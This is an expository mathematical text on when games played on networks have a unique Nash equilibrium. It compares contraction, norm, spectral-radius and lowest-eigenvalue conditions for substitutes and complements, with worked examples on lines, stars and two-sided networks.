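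By Banach's fixed-point theorem, every contraction of a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point. The best-response map B cannot have two, because it would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction must reduce it. A fixed point exists because the sequence x, B(x), B(B(x)), ... converges to one, with each step shorter than the last by at least a constant factor. Strategies need not have an upper limit. The same argument shows that repeated best responses converge to the equilibrium, which strong monotonicity alone does not ensure.

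On the line, ‖G‖∞ is 2, so this condition requires |K| below 0.5. If every agent responds to a weighted average of its neighbours, ‖G‖∞ is 1 and the condition becomes κ2 < κ1 on any network. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) obtains a condition of this form for games in which strategies are random processes over time. The condition guarantees a unique equilibrium on every graph where each agent has finitely many neighbours, even if there are infinitely many agents. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) gives a version of the spectral condition for symmetric networks, with the network's largest eigenvalue in place of ‖G‖2.

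### One number per pair of agents

The constants κ1 and κ2 come from the least curved and the most responsive agent, who may be different people. The P_Υ condition keeps more detail. For each agent i, let κ1^i be its own smallest curvature and κ2^i its own largest cross effect. The matrix Υ has κ1^i in the diagonal place of row i and −κ2^i G_ij in the other places. The condition is that Υ must be a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. (A principal minor is the determinant of what remains after deleting some rows and the columns with the same numbers.)

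For the linear-quadratic game on the line with |K| = 0.4, Υ is

```
  1    −0.4    0
−0.4     1   −0.4
  0    −0.4    1
```

The diagonal entries are 1, the two-by-two minors are 0.84, 1 and 0.84, and the determinant is 0.68. All are positive, so the condition holds. For general K, the determinant is 1 − 2K², which is positive when |K| < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the spectral-norm and row-sum conditions each imply the P_Υ condition, which gives F the uniform block P-property and so ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

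Υ does not record the sign of each influence. Suppose ten agents are all linked to one another with weight 1, and each a_i is 1. With K = 0.5, the game has a single equilibrium, in which everyone plays 1/5.5, or about 0.18. With K = −0.5 and no upper limit on strategies, it has none, because each agent would need to play 1 plus 4.5 times the average of the others' strategies. Υ is the same in both games, so no test based on Υ alone can confirm that the first has a single equilibrium without wrongly confirming the same for the second.

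Υ also includes only the largest cross effect, not the strategies at which it occurs. If each agent chooses several amounts, Υ reduces the table of effects between two agents to one number.

The matrix becomes much smaller when the network consists of communities whose members have no links to each other, such as internet providers, software vendors and their customers. Jin, Khalili and Liu, in *Games on Networks with Community Structure*, use one number per pair of communities, so a network of three communities requires only a three-by-three matrix, however many agents it has. The line consists of two such communities, the middle agent and the pair of ends. The effect of either community on the other has spectral norm √2|K|, so the matrix is

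```
   1      −√2|K|
−√2|K|      1
```

Its determinant is again 1 − 2K², so in this case the smaller matrix gives the same limit of 0.707.

### Symmetric and directed networks

On a symmetric network, the spectral-norm condition always permits at least as much influence as the row-sum condition, because ‖G‖2 ≤ ‖G‖∞. To prove this inequality, take an eigenvector of G for the eigenvalue ‖G‖2 and consider its largest entry. Multiplying the eigenvector by G multiplies this entry by exactly ‖G‖2. The result is also a weighted sum of entries no larger than the original one, so it is at most ‖G‖∞ times the original.

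The one-way line reverses this order, and the gap grows in larger networks of the same kind. In a directed star, the central agent influences all the others, who influence nobody. Each follower has one incoming link, so ‖G‖∞ is 1 for any number of followers. But a unit change at the centre directly affects N − 1 agents, so ‖G‖2 is √(N − 1).

Parise and Ozdaglar consider a star with six agents and K = 0.9, in which five followers respond to the centre and the centre responds to nobody. The row-sum condition holds, since 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but the spectral-norm condition fails, since 1 − 0.9√5 is about −1. Strong monotonicity also fails. If the centre's strategy falls by √5 and each follower's rises by 1, the own terms add up to 10 and the cross terms to −10.06, so the total is slightly negative. The equilibrium is still unique, because the centre's strategy doesn't depend on the followers' and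 determines each of theirs. If every a_i is 1, the centre plays 1 and each follower plays 0.1.

Reversing the arrows gives a network in which one agent responds to five others, who respond to nobody. The spectral norm is still √5, but the row-sum norm is 5, so the spectral condition allows |K| up to 0.447 and the row-sum condition only up to 0.2. For directed networks, neither condition implies the other.

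The row-sum condition can be better even when influence does not run entirely one way. Parise and Ozdaglar consider four agents who all influence each other, one of whom, a trend-setter, has much more influence than the rest. When the trend-setter's outgoing links have weight 1 and all other links have weight 0.1, the spectral norm is 1.7437 and the row-sum norm is 1.2. With complements of strength δ, meaning K = −δ, the spectral-norm condition guarantees uniqueness for δ below 0.5735 and the row-sum condition for δ below 0.8333.

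### Sharper conditions

When K rises to 1.1 in the six-agent star, both norm conditions fail, although the centre still ignores everyone and each follower still has only one best response. The row-sum proof fails because it measures every agent's change in the same unit. If a follower's change counts half as much as the centre's, a change of 1 at the centre moves each follower by 1.1, which counts as 0.55, so the best response is a contraction under this weighting.

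*Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* derives a general condition from this method. Let R be the matrix with entries κ2^i G_ij/κ1^i. Entry (i, j) bounds how far agent i's best response moves when agent j's strategy changes by one unit. The paper shows that exactly one equilibrium exists if the spectral radius of R, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

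The proof finds a suitable unit for each agent. Choose a number c between the spectral radius and 1, and define the list of units

w = (1/c)**1** + (1/c²)R**1** + (1/c³)R²**1** + …,

where **1** is a list of ones. The sum converges because c exceeds the spectral radius, and every entry of w is positive. Multiplying by R gives Rw = cw − **1**, which is less than cw in every place. If the distance between two lists is the largest value of |x_i − y_i|/w_i, each application of the best response therefore shrinks it by a factor of c or less.

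The spectral radius is never larger than the row-sum norm or the spectral norm, so this condition holds whenever either norm condition does. In the star, the spectral radius is zero, so uniqueness holds for every K. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) gives the version for linear best responses.

Several other recent papers reach the same condition by different routes. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies games with private information, and shows that some choice of units brings every row sum below 1 exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. Sharma (2025), in *Small-Gain Nash*, changes the weights in the monotonicity sum instead, as Rosen did. With curvatures μ_i, bounds L_ij on the effect of agent j on agent i, and positive weights w_i, Sharma requires the matrix with entries

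2w_i μ_i on the diagonal and −(w_i L_ij + w_j L_ji) elsewhere

to be positive definite. In the six-agent star with K = 0.9, a weight just above 1.0125 on the centre is enough to restore strong monotonicity.

Sharma's matrix at these weights is WΥ + ΥᵀW, where W is the diagonal matrix of weights and Υᵀ is the transpose of Υ. Since Υ has no positive entries off the diagonal, a standard theorem implies that suitable weights exist exactly when Υ is a P-matrix, and that this happens exactly when the spectral radius of R is below 1. The P_Υ condition, the change of units and Sharma's reweighting therefore allow the same games. They differ in the calculation they require and in what else their proofs establish.

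With two agents, the condition is that the product of the two cross effects is smaller than the product of the two curvatures. If K_1 = 3, K_2 = 0.2 and both curvatures are 1, the product of the cross effects is 0.6, so there is one equilibrium, although κ2 = 3 violates both norm conditions. *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best Response Maps* (2026) proves a form of this result that requires the cost function of only one agent. The other agent is represented by its best response, which must not change too fast as the first agent's strategy changes.

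All these tests still discard signs. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* also gives a condition that retains them. In the monotonicity sum, the influence of agent j on agent i and the influence of i on j multiply the same product d_i d_j, so only their sum matters. For complements of strength δ and κ1 = 1, the condition is that δ times the largest eigenvalue of (G + Gᵀ)/2 must be below 1. (For substitutes on a symmetric network, the same reasoning leads to a condition on the lowest eigenvalue.)

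Opposite influences can cancel in the monotonicity test. Suppose agent 1 wants to match agent 2 while agent 2 wants to differ from agent 1, with K_1 = −V and K_2 = V. The cross terms −V d_1 d_2 and V d_1 d_2 sum to zero, so F is strongly monotone for every V. The spectral radius of R is V, so the spectral-radius test works only for V below 1. With a one-way link, the spectral radius is zero at any strength, so that test always works, but strong monotonicity requires a strength below 2. Neither test is better for all games, though the two coincide for complements on a symmetric network.

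The trend-setter network shows how much the choice of test can matter:

| Measure of the network | Value | One equilibrium for δ below |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of G | 1.7437 | 0.5735 |
| Row-sum norm of G | 1.2 | 0.8333 |
| Largest eigenvalue of (G + Gᵀ)/2 | 1.058 | 0.945 |
| Spectral radius of G | 0.657 | 1.523 |

The last limit cannot be raised when efforts are unbounded, because at or above it a game in which every private benefit is positive has no equilibrium.

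### Several activities and a shared budget

Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2018) let each agent choose its effort in two activities, A and B. In the version that Parise and Ozdaglar analyse, agent i's payoff is

a_A x_A − x_A²/2 + a_B x_B − x_B²/2 − βx_A x_B + δ(x_A z_A + x_B z_B) + μ(x_A z_B + x_B z_A).

Here β lies between −1 and 1 and links an agent's own two activities. It is positive for activities that replace each other, such as crime and education, and negative for activities that go together, such as crime and drug use. The parameter δ measures the neighbours' influence within an activity, and μ measures their influence across activities.

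Both norm conditions carry over once lengths replace absolute values in the proofs. D_i and K_i are now small matrices. The own curvature is the smallest eigenvalue of any D_i, and the cross effect is the largest spectral norm of any K_i:

κ1 = 1 − |β| and κ2 = |δ| + |μ|.

The link between the activities lowers κ1 because switching effort from one to the other changes marginal costs by less than changing one activity alone. If β = 0.5 and an agent moves one unit of effort from B to A, the extra A raises the marginal cost of A by 1 and the reduction in B lowers it by 0.5, for a net rise of 0.5.

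On the three-agent line with β = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and μ = −0.1, we have κ1 = 0.5 and κ2 = 0.3. The spectral-norm condition holds because 0.3√2, about 0.42, is less than κ1, but the row-sum condition fails because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 is greater than κ1.

Chen and colleagues placed no constraints on the efforts. Parise and Ozdaglar's conditions also apply when each agent has one budget for both activities, and the required inequality stays the same. In the earlier example where a budget produced three equilibria, κ1 was 1, κ2 was 3 and both norms of the network were 1, so both conditions failed. With a cross effect below 1 instead of 3, that game would have one equilibrium with or without the budget.

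### Nonlinear costs

Nothing in the proofs requires quadratic costs. Parise and Ozdaglar apply them to costs of the form

J_i = q_i(x_i) + f_i(z_i)x_i,

where κ1 is the smallest curvature of any q_i and κ2 the steepest slope of any f_i.

The curvature can differ a lot from 1, its value in the linear-quadratic game. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* includes a model in which x_i is the probability that consumer i adopts a product, and q_i(x) is x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) plus a linear term. Its second derivative, 1/(x(1 − x)), has a minimum of 4 at x = ½. The network can therefore have four times as much influence as in the linear-quadratic game, so on the line uniqueness holds for strengths below 4/√2, or 2.83, instead of 0.707.

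Melo's market, a network version of Cournot competition, is another case. A firm's price falls with its own output and with θ times that of its neighbours. Let demand be linear with slope b, and let each firm's production cost be cx_i²/2. Each extra unit of a firm's own output lowers its marginal revenue by 2b and raises its marginal cost by c, so κ1 = 2b + c. An extra unit of its neighbours' aggregate output lowers its marginal revenue by bθ, so κ2 = bθ. Without production costs, the spectral-norm condition becomes θ‖G‖2 < 2, which is twice the limit in the linear-quadratic game.

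The conditions require that others affect an agent only through its neighbour aggregate. In *Network Contest Games*, Boosey and Brown study contests for a prize, such as several neighbourhoods lobbying for the same public facility. A player's chance of winning is its share of total effort, and a player who loses still gains or suffers if a neighbour wins. Total effort and the neighbours' efforts both matter, so no single aggregate is enough. Boosey and Brown note that the variational-inequality results do not apply, and they prove uniqueness by another method.

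### A race between two competitors

In the race game, the best response a + γz(b − z), capped at b, minimises the cost x²/2 − (a + γz(b − z))x over x between a and b. So κ1 is 1, and κ2 is the largest value of γ|b − 2z| for z between a and b.

Suppose a = 1, b = 5, and two competitors respond to each other. The response is steepest at z = 5, where its slope is −5γ. Both norms of the network are 1, so the conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium for γ below 0.2.

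Parise and Ozdaglar find that there is in fact only one equilibrium up to γ = 0.4866. A short calculation explains this number. Away from the cap, an equilibrium satisfies

- x_1 = 1 + γx_2(5 − x_2)
- x_2 = 1 + γx_1(5 − x_1)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

x_1 − x_2 = γ(x_1 − x_2)(x_1 + x_2 − 5).

Either the two efforts are equal or x_1 + x_2 = 5 + 1/γ. An equilibrium with equal efforts exists for every γ. For unequal efforts, adding the two original equations gives the product x_1x_2 = (4 + 1/γ)/γ. Two different real numbers have this sum and product only if the square of the sum exceeds four times the product, which means

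25 − 6/γ − 3/γ² > 0.

This holds for γ above 0.4866. At γ = 0.6, for example, there are three equilibria. Both competitors can play 3.77, or either one can play 4.62 while the other, discouraged, plays 2.04. For γ ≥ 1, the unequal equilibria are (5, 1) and (1, 5).

For γ between 0.2 and 0.4866, the equilibrium is unique even though the condition fails. The condition is only sufficient, so its failure is not evidence of several equilibria. The gap arises because κ2 is the slope at an effort of 5, which neither competitor would choose. At γ = 0.2 both choose √5, about 2.24, where the slope of the best response is only 0.11.

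Leaving out such strategies improves the guarantee. Since z(5 − z) is at most 6.25, no best response exceeds 1 + 6.25γ, and every equilibrium lies between 1 and 1 + 6.25γ. For γ below ⅓, the best response is steepest on this shorter range at z = 1, where its slope is 3γ, so the condition now guarantees uniqueness. The best responses to efforts in this range fill a still shorter one, and a second round extends the guarantee to about 0.427. Further rounds extend it to every γ below 0.4866, because the range can stop shrinking only at a pair of efforts that are best responses to each other, and below 0.4866 the two efforts in any such pair are equal.

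This refinement relies on the exact shape of the best response and on there being only two competitors. The original limit of 0.2 can be applied without knowing the equilibrium or the details of the network, and it holds for any number of competitors who each respond to a weighted average of their rivals' strategies.

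## Uniqueness when efforts are substitutes

Because the norm conditions ignore the sign of influence, they can be far too strict for substitutes. For the ten fully linked agents in the previous section, both norms are 9, so both conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium only for |K| below 1/9. This bound cannot be improved for complements with no upper limit on effort, but for substitutes the equilibrium is unique for every K below 1.

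The difference comes from the lowest eigenvalue. If the network is symmetric and each strategy is a single number, a game of substitutes has only one equilibrium when

κ1 − κ2|λmin(G)| > 0.

Since |λmin(G)| is at most ‖G‖2, the condition on λmin(G) is never stricter than the spectral-norm condition, and it is often much weaker. For example, in the network of ten agents, λmin(G) is −1.

### The potential function

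Bramoullé and colleagues prove the result for linear best responses by replacing the agents' separate problems with one minimization problem. Let every agent have the same K. Written for costs, their potential function is

U(x) = ½ Σ x_i² + K Σ G_ij x_i x_j − Σ a_i x_i,

where the middle sum counts each linked pair once. Its derivative with respect to x_i is x_i + K z_i − a_i, which is agent i's marginal cost. So when one agent changes its strategy, U changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost. On the three-agent line with K = 0.4, if everyone plays 1 and the middle agent then drops to 0.2, its own cost falls by 0.32, from 0.30 to −0.02. U also falls by 0.32, from −0.70 to −1.02.

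The proof has four steps.

1. Every minimum of U is an equilibrium. If some agent could lower its cost by switching alone, the switch would lower U as well.
2. If U is convex, every equilibrium is a minimum. The variational inequality F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 then states that U does not fall in any feasible direction from x*, and a convex function with this property at a point has its minimum there.
3. If U is strictly convex, it has exactly one minimum. Two minima would have a lower point between them. A minimum exists even without an upper limit on effort, because a strictly convex quadratic function eventually rises in every direction.
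4. The second derivatives of U form the matrix I + KG, so U is strictly convex exactly when this matrix is positive definite. Its eigenvalues are 1 + Kλ, one for each eigenvalue λ of G. For K > 0 the smallest is 1 + Kλmin(G), which is positive when K|λmin(G)| < 1.

The result also covers the farmers in the seed example, since their best responses are the same.

On the line, λmin(G) is −√2 and the limit is 0.707. Bramoullé and colleagues compare their condition with the 2006 condition of Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, which requires K to be below 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network of missing links. The line lacks only the link between its ends, so λ = 1 and the older limit is 0.5, the point at which the middle agent stops contributing. The older condition guarantees an equilibrium in which everyone is active, whereas the newer one also covers equilibria in which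 some agents do nothing.

The potential U differs from the agents' total cost because a link between two agents adds K G_ij x_i x_j to the cost of each, but U counts this term only once. On the line with K = 0.4, the equilibrium minimizes U and has a total cost of −0.82. Total cost would fall to −1 if the ends played 1 and the middle agent played 0, but the middle agent would not choose 0.

The potential also shows that adding a link cannot raise total effort when every a_i is 1. In equilibrium, each agent either plays zero or has zero marginal cost, so U equals −½ Σ a_i x_i. Adding a link cannot lower U at any list of nonnegative strategies, so it cannot lower the minimum of U, which is minus half of total effort when every a_i is 1. For example, closing the line into a triangle lowers total effort from 2.06 to 1.67, even though the middle agent's effort rises from 0.29 to 0.56.

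When some links are substitutes and others complements, the potential and the proof stay the same if the complements enter G as negative entries. Melo instead splits the links into two networks, G⁻ for substitutes and G⁺ for complements. When all the effects have strength K, this gives the condition K(|λmin(G⁻)| + λmax(G⁺)) < 1, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. On a line with one link of each kind, the split requires K < 0.5, while the lowest eigenvalue of the signed matrix requires only K < 0.707. The split is stricter because it adds the effects of the worst pattern in each network, even when the two patterns can't occur at once.

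### Two-sided networks

The lowest eigenvalue, λmin(G), is the smallest value of d·Gd over all unit vectors d. If d represents a change in the agents' efforts, each link contributes 2G_ij d_i d_j, which is positive when the two agents move in the same direction and negative when they move in opposite directions. So λmin(G) is far below zero when the agents form two groups with many links between them and few inside them. In such a network, if one group increases its effort, the other reduces its own, which gives the first group a reason to increase its effort further.

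Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six agents in which every agent has three neighbours. In the first, the agents form two groups of three, and each agent is linked to everyone in the other group. In the second, called a prism, the agents form two triangles, and each agent is also linked to one agent in the other triangle. Both norms are 3 for both networks, but λmin is −3 for the first and −2 for the prism. The guarantee therefore holds for K up to 1/3 in the first and up to 1/2 in the prism.

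If one agent in the two-group network increases its effort slightly, its three neighbours all reduce theirs. These neighbours aren't linked to each other, so one's cut doesn't limit another's. In the prism, two of the neighbours are linked, and each cuts less because the other is also cutting.

Removing a link can make the condition harder to satisfy. In the prism, removing one side of a triangle lowers λmin from −2 to about −2.22, which reduces the limit on K from 0.5 to 0.45. λmin falls because the two agents on that side have the same sign in an eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue.

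The same reasoning applies to research by firms in two towns, each with four firms in a ring. Bramoullé and colleagues add four links in two ways, both of which give every firm three neighbours. If every firm gets a partner in the other town, λmin is −3. If only two firms in each town get a distant partner, and the other two are linked to each other, λmin is about −2.24. For K = 0.4, the second, more local network has a single equilibrium, in which every firm does the same amount of research. The condition fails for the first network, where research can become concentrated in a few firms.

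Networks of several groups lie between the two-sided network and the complete one. Suppose twelve agents form groups of equal size, and each agent is linked to everyone outside its own group and no one inside it. In the pattern for the lowest eigenvalue, one group moves up by 1 and another moves down by 1. For each agent in the first group, the total of the neighbours' strategies then changes by minus the group size. For agents in the remaining groups, the two movements cancel. So λmin is minus the group size, however many groups there are.

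| Groups | ‖G‖2 | λmin(G) | Limit on K from the spectral norm | Limit on K from λmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 6 | 6 | −6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 groups of 4 | 8 | −4 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 6 groups of 2 | 10 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 12 single agents | 11 | −1 | 0.09 | 1 |

More groups mean more links, which tightens the norm condition but relaxes the one for substitutes. The group-by-group matrix of Jin and colleagues gives the same limits as the spectral norm here, because it records only the size of each influence. For games with symmetric influences, they also state a version of their condition in terms of a lowest eigenvalue. But every influence enters their matrix with a minus sign, so this version limits the *largest* eigenvalue of the influences between groups. The matrix loses nothing with two groups but misses the cancellation with three or more. Unlike the lowest-eigenvalue condition,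 the matrix condition also works when influence runs in only one direction.

The number of links alone does not determine the lowest eigenvalue, λmin. Bramoullé and colleagues place 19 agents on a circle and link each to its nearest neighbours. With two neighbours each, λmin is about −2. It reaches its lowest value, about −4, when each agent has fourteen neighbours, and is −1 when all agents are linked to each other.

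### Agents who differ in sensitivity

For nonlinear costs there may be no potential, but Parise and Ozdaglar show that the condition still works if all agents have the same sensitivity K at any given list of strategies. K may change as the strategies change. For a change d in strategies,

d·(D + KG)d = Σ D_i d_i² + K d·Gd ≥ (κ1 − κ2|λmin(G)|)‖d‖².

F is therefore strongly monotone, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

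This argument can fail if sensitivities differ. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with ten agents on the complete network, nine with K_i = 0.1 and one with K_i = 0.9. Since κ1 = 1, κ2 = 0.9 and λmin = −1, the condition holds with 0.1 to spare. Now let the nine each do 1 unit less and the tenth 4 units more:

- The aggregate of each of the nine falls by 4, so its marginal cost changes by −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. Multiplied by its own change of −1, this gives 1.4, or 12.6 for all nine.
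- The tenth agent's aggregate falls by 9, so its marginal cost changes by 4 − 8.1 = −4.1. Multiplied by 4, this gives −16.4.

The total is −3.8, so F is not even monotone. The P_Υ condition also fails, because it does not depend on the sign of the influence. Yet there is only one equilibrium. If every a_i is 1, the nine each play 1/1.8, about 0.56, and the tenth plays 0.

The proof divides each agent's cost by its own K_i. This changes no best response, but it makes the influence between each pair of agents symmetric again, and the game then has the potential

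Σ (x_i²/2 − a_i x_i)/K_i + Σ G_ij x_i x_j,

where the second sum again counts each pair once. The matrix of second derivatives is K⁻¹ + G, where K⁻¹ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/K_i. Its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.11, so the potential is strictly convex. In the calculation above, dividing by K_i turns the two terms into 126 and −18.2, and their sum is positive.

Bramoullé and colleagues use another form of the same rescaling, replacing each weight G_ij with √(K_i K_j) G_ij and requiring the lowest eigenvalue of the new matrix to be above −1. For the ten agents it is −0.58, so this test is less restrictive than one based only on the most sensitive agent. The test also covers agents who respond to the average of their neighbours, since an average is a sum divided by the number of neighbours. On the complete network of ten, the limit for substitutes is then K =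 9, compared with 1 from the row-sum condition.

With nonlinear costs, each K_i may vary with the strategies, so no fixed set of weights may work for every pair of lists. The P-property does not need fixed weights. Take two lists x and y with difference d. By the mean value theorem, agent i's marginal cost changes by D_i d_i + K_i(Gd)_i, with D_i and K_i measured somewhere between the two lists, possibly at a different point for each agent. Multiply this change by d_i, divide by K_i and add over all agents. The result is

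Σ (D_i/K_i)d_i² + d·Gd ≥ (κ1/κ2 − |λmin(G)|)‖d‖².

The right-hand side is positive under the condition, so at least one agent's term must be positive by a fixed margin. If every K_i stays above some positive number, F has the uniform P-property, and the game has exactly one equilibrium when the limits on each agent's strategy don't depend on the other agents' strategies. If the K_i are positive but can get arbitrarily close to zero, there is at most one equilibrium, and proving that one exists requires a separate argument, such as one based on bounded strategy sets.

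Melo makes the stronger claim that the lowest-eigenvalue condition makes every game of substitutes strongly monotone, even when sensitivities differ. The nine-and-one game is a counterexample. Melo derives a bound by replacing every cross effect with the largest one, assuming that this can only lower the lowest eigenvalue. Larger weights never lower the largest eigenvalue of a nonnegative matrix, but they can move the lowest in either direction. For the ten agents, the symmetric part of the cross effects has a lowest eigenvalue of −1.15, which is below Melo's lower bound of −0.9.

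When the others affect an agent only through a weighted sum with fixed symmetric weights, the P-property still implies that the equilibrium is unique. But Melo also allows the strength of the effect to differ from link to link while G records only which links exist, and then uniqueness can fail. Suppose four agents with a_i = 1 are all linked and form two pairs, with an effect of 0.01 within a pair and 0.9 between pairs. The largest effect is 0.9 and λmin(G) is −1, so Melo's theorem implies a single equilibrium. Yet there is an equilibrium in which both members of one pair play 0.99 and the other pair plays 0, and another with the pairs reversed. The strong links form a two-sided network, which a weight matrix with the actual strengths would show but G does not, because it counts the weak links equally.

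### Demand for public goods

Differences in sensitivity arise naturally when people divide an income between private consumption and a public good. Allouch (2015) studied this problem on a network, and Melo restates the condition for uniqueness. Person i has income w_i and also enjoys the amount z_i that neighbours provide. The function γ_i gives the total amount of the public good that the person wants when income and the neighbours' provision together are worth w_i + z_i. The person supplies what is missing:

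x_i = γ_i(w_i + z_i) − z_i, or zero if this is negative.

When the neighbours provide one more unit of the good, person i wants the total to rise by γ_i′, the slope of γ_i, and so provides 1 − γ_i′ less. The sensitivity K_i is therefore 1 − γ_i′, which can differ between people and change with income.

Economists call a good normal if people want more of it as their income rises. If both the public and the private good are normal, γ_i′ is between 0 and 1. Allouch's condition, *network normality*, raises the lower limit:

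1 − 1/|λmin(G)| < γ_i′ < 1.

On a complete network the lower limit is zero, so ordinary normality is enough for uniqueness. On the three-agent line, each person must spend more than 29 per cent of any extra income on the public good. In the network of two groups of six, the share rises to 83 per cent, which few public goods are likely to attract. The more two-sided the network, the more people's demand for the public good must grow with income to stop them from cutting back sharply when their neighbours give.

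Melo rederives this result from strong monotonicity, but that argument has the same gap when the slopes differ between players. The P-property argument covers that case, as long as every γ_i′ stays at least a fixed distance inside both limits.

### Several strategies for each agent

With several activities, the simplest case is again the one in which all agents have the same sensitivities. In the two-activity game of the previous section, let the neighbours' influence within each activity be negative (δ < 0) and stronger than the influence across activities (|μ| < |δ|). Parise and Ozdaglar show that the equilibrium is unique if

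1 − |β| − (|δ| + |μ|)|λmin(G)| > 0.

With β = 0.5, δ = −0.2 and μ = 0.1, the new condition holds on a triangle, where its left-hand side is 0.2. The spectral-norm condition fails there because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5. The new condition also allows a shared budget for the two activities, because F is strongly monotone.

Rébillé and Richefort use a different method to study people who contribute to several public goods, such as a farmer who tries out both a new crop and a new irrigation technique. Each person's cost depends on their total contribution to all goods. Peer influences may differ between people and between goods. The equilibrium is unique if nobody can contribute to more than two goods and if, for each person and each good, the weights on others' contributions add up to less than 1.

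To see why, suppose there are two equilibria, x and y. Find the contribution that differs most between them, and let it be larger in x by an amount m.

- None of the other contributions to this good is smaller in x by more than m, and their weights add up to less than 1. The contributor therefore enjoys more of the good in x, and one more unit is worth less there than in y.
- The contributor gives to at most one other good, and that contribution is smaller in x by at most m. The total contribution is therefore at least as large in x, and its marginal cost is at least as high.
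- In x the contributor gives a positive amount, so marginal benefit equals marginal cost. In y, marginal benefit must then exceed marginal cost. The contributor would want to give more, so y is not an equilibrium.

With three goods, the other two contributions could both fall by m, and the second step would fail. The condition limits row sums, as a bound on the row-sum norm does, so a small |λmin| does not make it easier to satisfy.

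In 2018 Parise and Ozdaglar described the combination of several activities and unequal sensitivities as an open problem for the lowest-eigenvalue condition. Each agent's sensitivity is then a small matrix K_i. The problem is easy if every K_i is a positive multiple k_i of the same symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Dividing agent i's terms by k_i then works as before, and the equilibrium is unique.

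In general, however, the condition is not enough. Take ten agents on the complete network, in two teams of five. Members of the first team have a private benefit of 1 from activity A and none from activity B, and for the second team it is the reverse. Efforts cannot be negative, and each activity costs half the square of its amount. The sensitivity matrices are

```
First team:         Second team:
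0.20  0.38          0.75  0.38
0.38  0.75          0.38  0.20
```

Both matrices are positive definite with spectral norm 0.944. Since κ1 = 1 and λmin = −1, the condition holds. Nobody does the activity that gives them no private benefit, because the others' efforts only make it less attractive. If the first team plays 1/1.8, about 0.56, in activity A, the second team's return on activity B is 1 − 0.38 × 5 × 0.56, which is negative, so its members do nothing. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and in a third equilibrium everyone plays 0.27. Each agent's effort responds almost twice as strongly to the other team's efforts as to those of its own team, so the game behaves like one on a two-sided network even though G is complete.

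## Uniqueness when efforts are complements

For complements, write δ = −K for the strength of influence, so that δ is positive, and let every agent have the same δ. The best response is then a_i + δz_i. If every a_i is positive, no agent ever plays zero, so an equilibrium without an upper limit on effort is a nonnegative solution of

x = a + δGx.

### Adding up paths

Replacing the x on the right with the whole right-hand side, again and again, gives

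x = a + δGa + δ²G²a + δ³G³a + …

The entry of Gᵏ in row i and column j is the total weight of all paths of k links through which agent j influences agent i. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its links, and a path may visit the same agent several times. An agent's effort is therefore its own private benefit plus, for every path that reaches it, the private benefit of the agent at the start of the path, multiplied by the path's weight and by a factor of δ for each link.

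On the three-agent line with δ = 0.4 and a_i = 1, the first terms are:

| Links in the path | Added to each end | Added to the middle | Total, ends | Total, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.72 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.256 | 1.85 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 1.95 | 2.48 |

The running totals are the agents' strategies after each round of best responses when they all start at 1. Each term is 0.32 times the one two rows above, so the full sum is (1.4, 1.8, 1.4)/(1 − 0.32), or about (2.06, 2.65, 2.06).

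For a connected symmetric network and positive a_i, the sum converges exactly when δλmax(G) < 1. If we split a into eigenvectors of G, each step multiplies the part for eigenvalue λ by δλ, so that part forms a geometric series. No eigenvalue of a nonnegative matrix is larger in absolute value than λmax, so every series converges if δλmax < 1. The eigenvector for λmax has only positive entries, so a vector of positive private benefits always has a nonzero component along it, and the series for that component diverges if δλmax ≥ 1.

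When the sum converges, it equals (I − δG)⁻¹a. The inverse may also exist for larger δ, but the formula then no longer gives an equilibrium. On the line with δ = 0.8, for example, it gives efforts of −6.4 and −9.3. Ballester and colleagues prove that the inverse exists and has no negative entries if and only if δλmax < 1. On a directed network, the spectral radius replaces λmax.

### Bonacich centrality

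If every a_i is 1, the equilibrium is b = (I − δG)⁻¹**1**. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich had proposed this list in 1987, up to a change of scale, as a measure of people's importance in a network. Each entry satisfies

b_i = 1 + δ(G_i1 b_1 + … + G_iN b_N),

so an agent is central if its neighbours are central. The factor δ determines how much distant agents count. When δ is close to zero, the ranking depends almost entirely on the total weight of an agent's links, and as δ rises, longer paths become more important.

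The full model of Ballester and colleagues also has a uniform substitution effect γ, for example because criminals compete for the same victims. In units where own curvature and private benefits are 1, their equilibrium is

x_i = b_i/(1 + γ(b_1 + … + b_N)).

The substitution effect reduces everyone's effort by the same proportion. On the line with δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the efforts fall from (2.06, 2.65, 2.06) to (1.23, 1.58, 1.23), and the middle agent still accounts for 39 per cent of the total. The condition for a unique equilibrium remains δλmax < 1, however large γ is.

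If agents' private benefits differ, their efforts are given by the weighted centrality (I − δG)⁻¹a, in which each path counts in proportion to the private benefit of the agent where the influence begins.

### Why the lowest eigenvalue does not help

For substitutes on a complete network, the limit on the strength of influence was 1 for any number of agents, because λmin = −1. For complements, the limit is 1/(N − 1).

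In a complete network of N agents with δ = 1/(N − 1) and no private benefits, each agent's best response is the average of the others' strategies. Any profile in which all agents play the same strategy is therefore an equilibrium. The game has infinitely many equilibria, even though δ|λmin| is only 1/(N − 1), or about 0.11 for ten agents.

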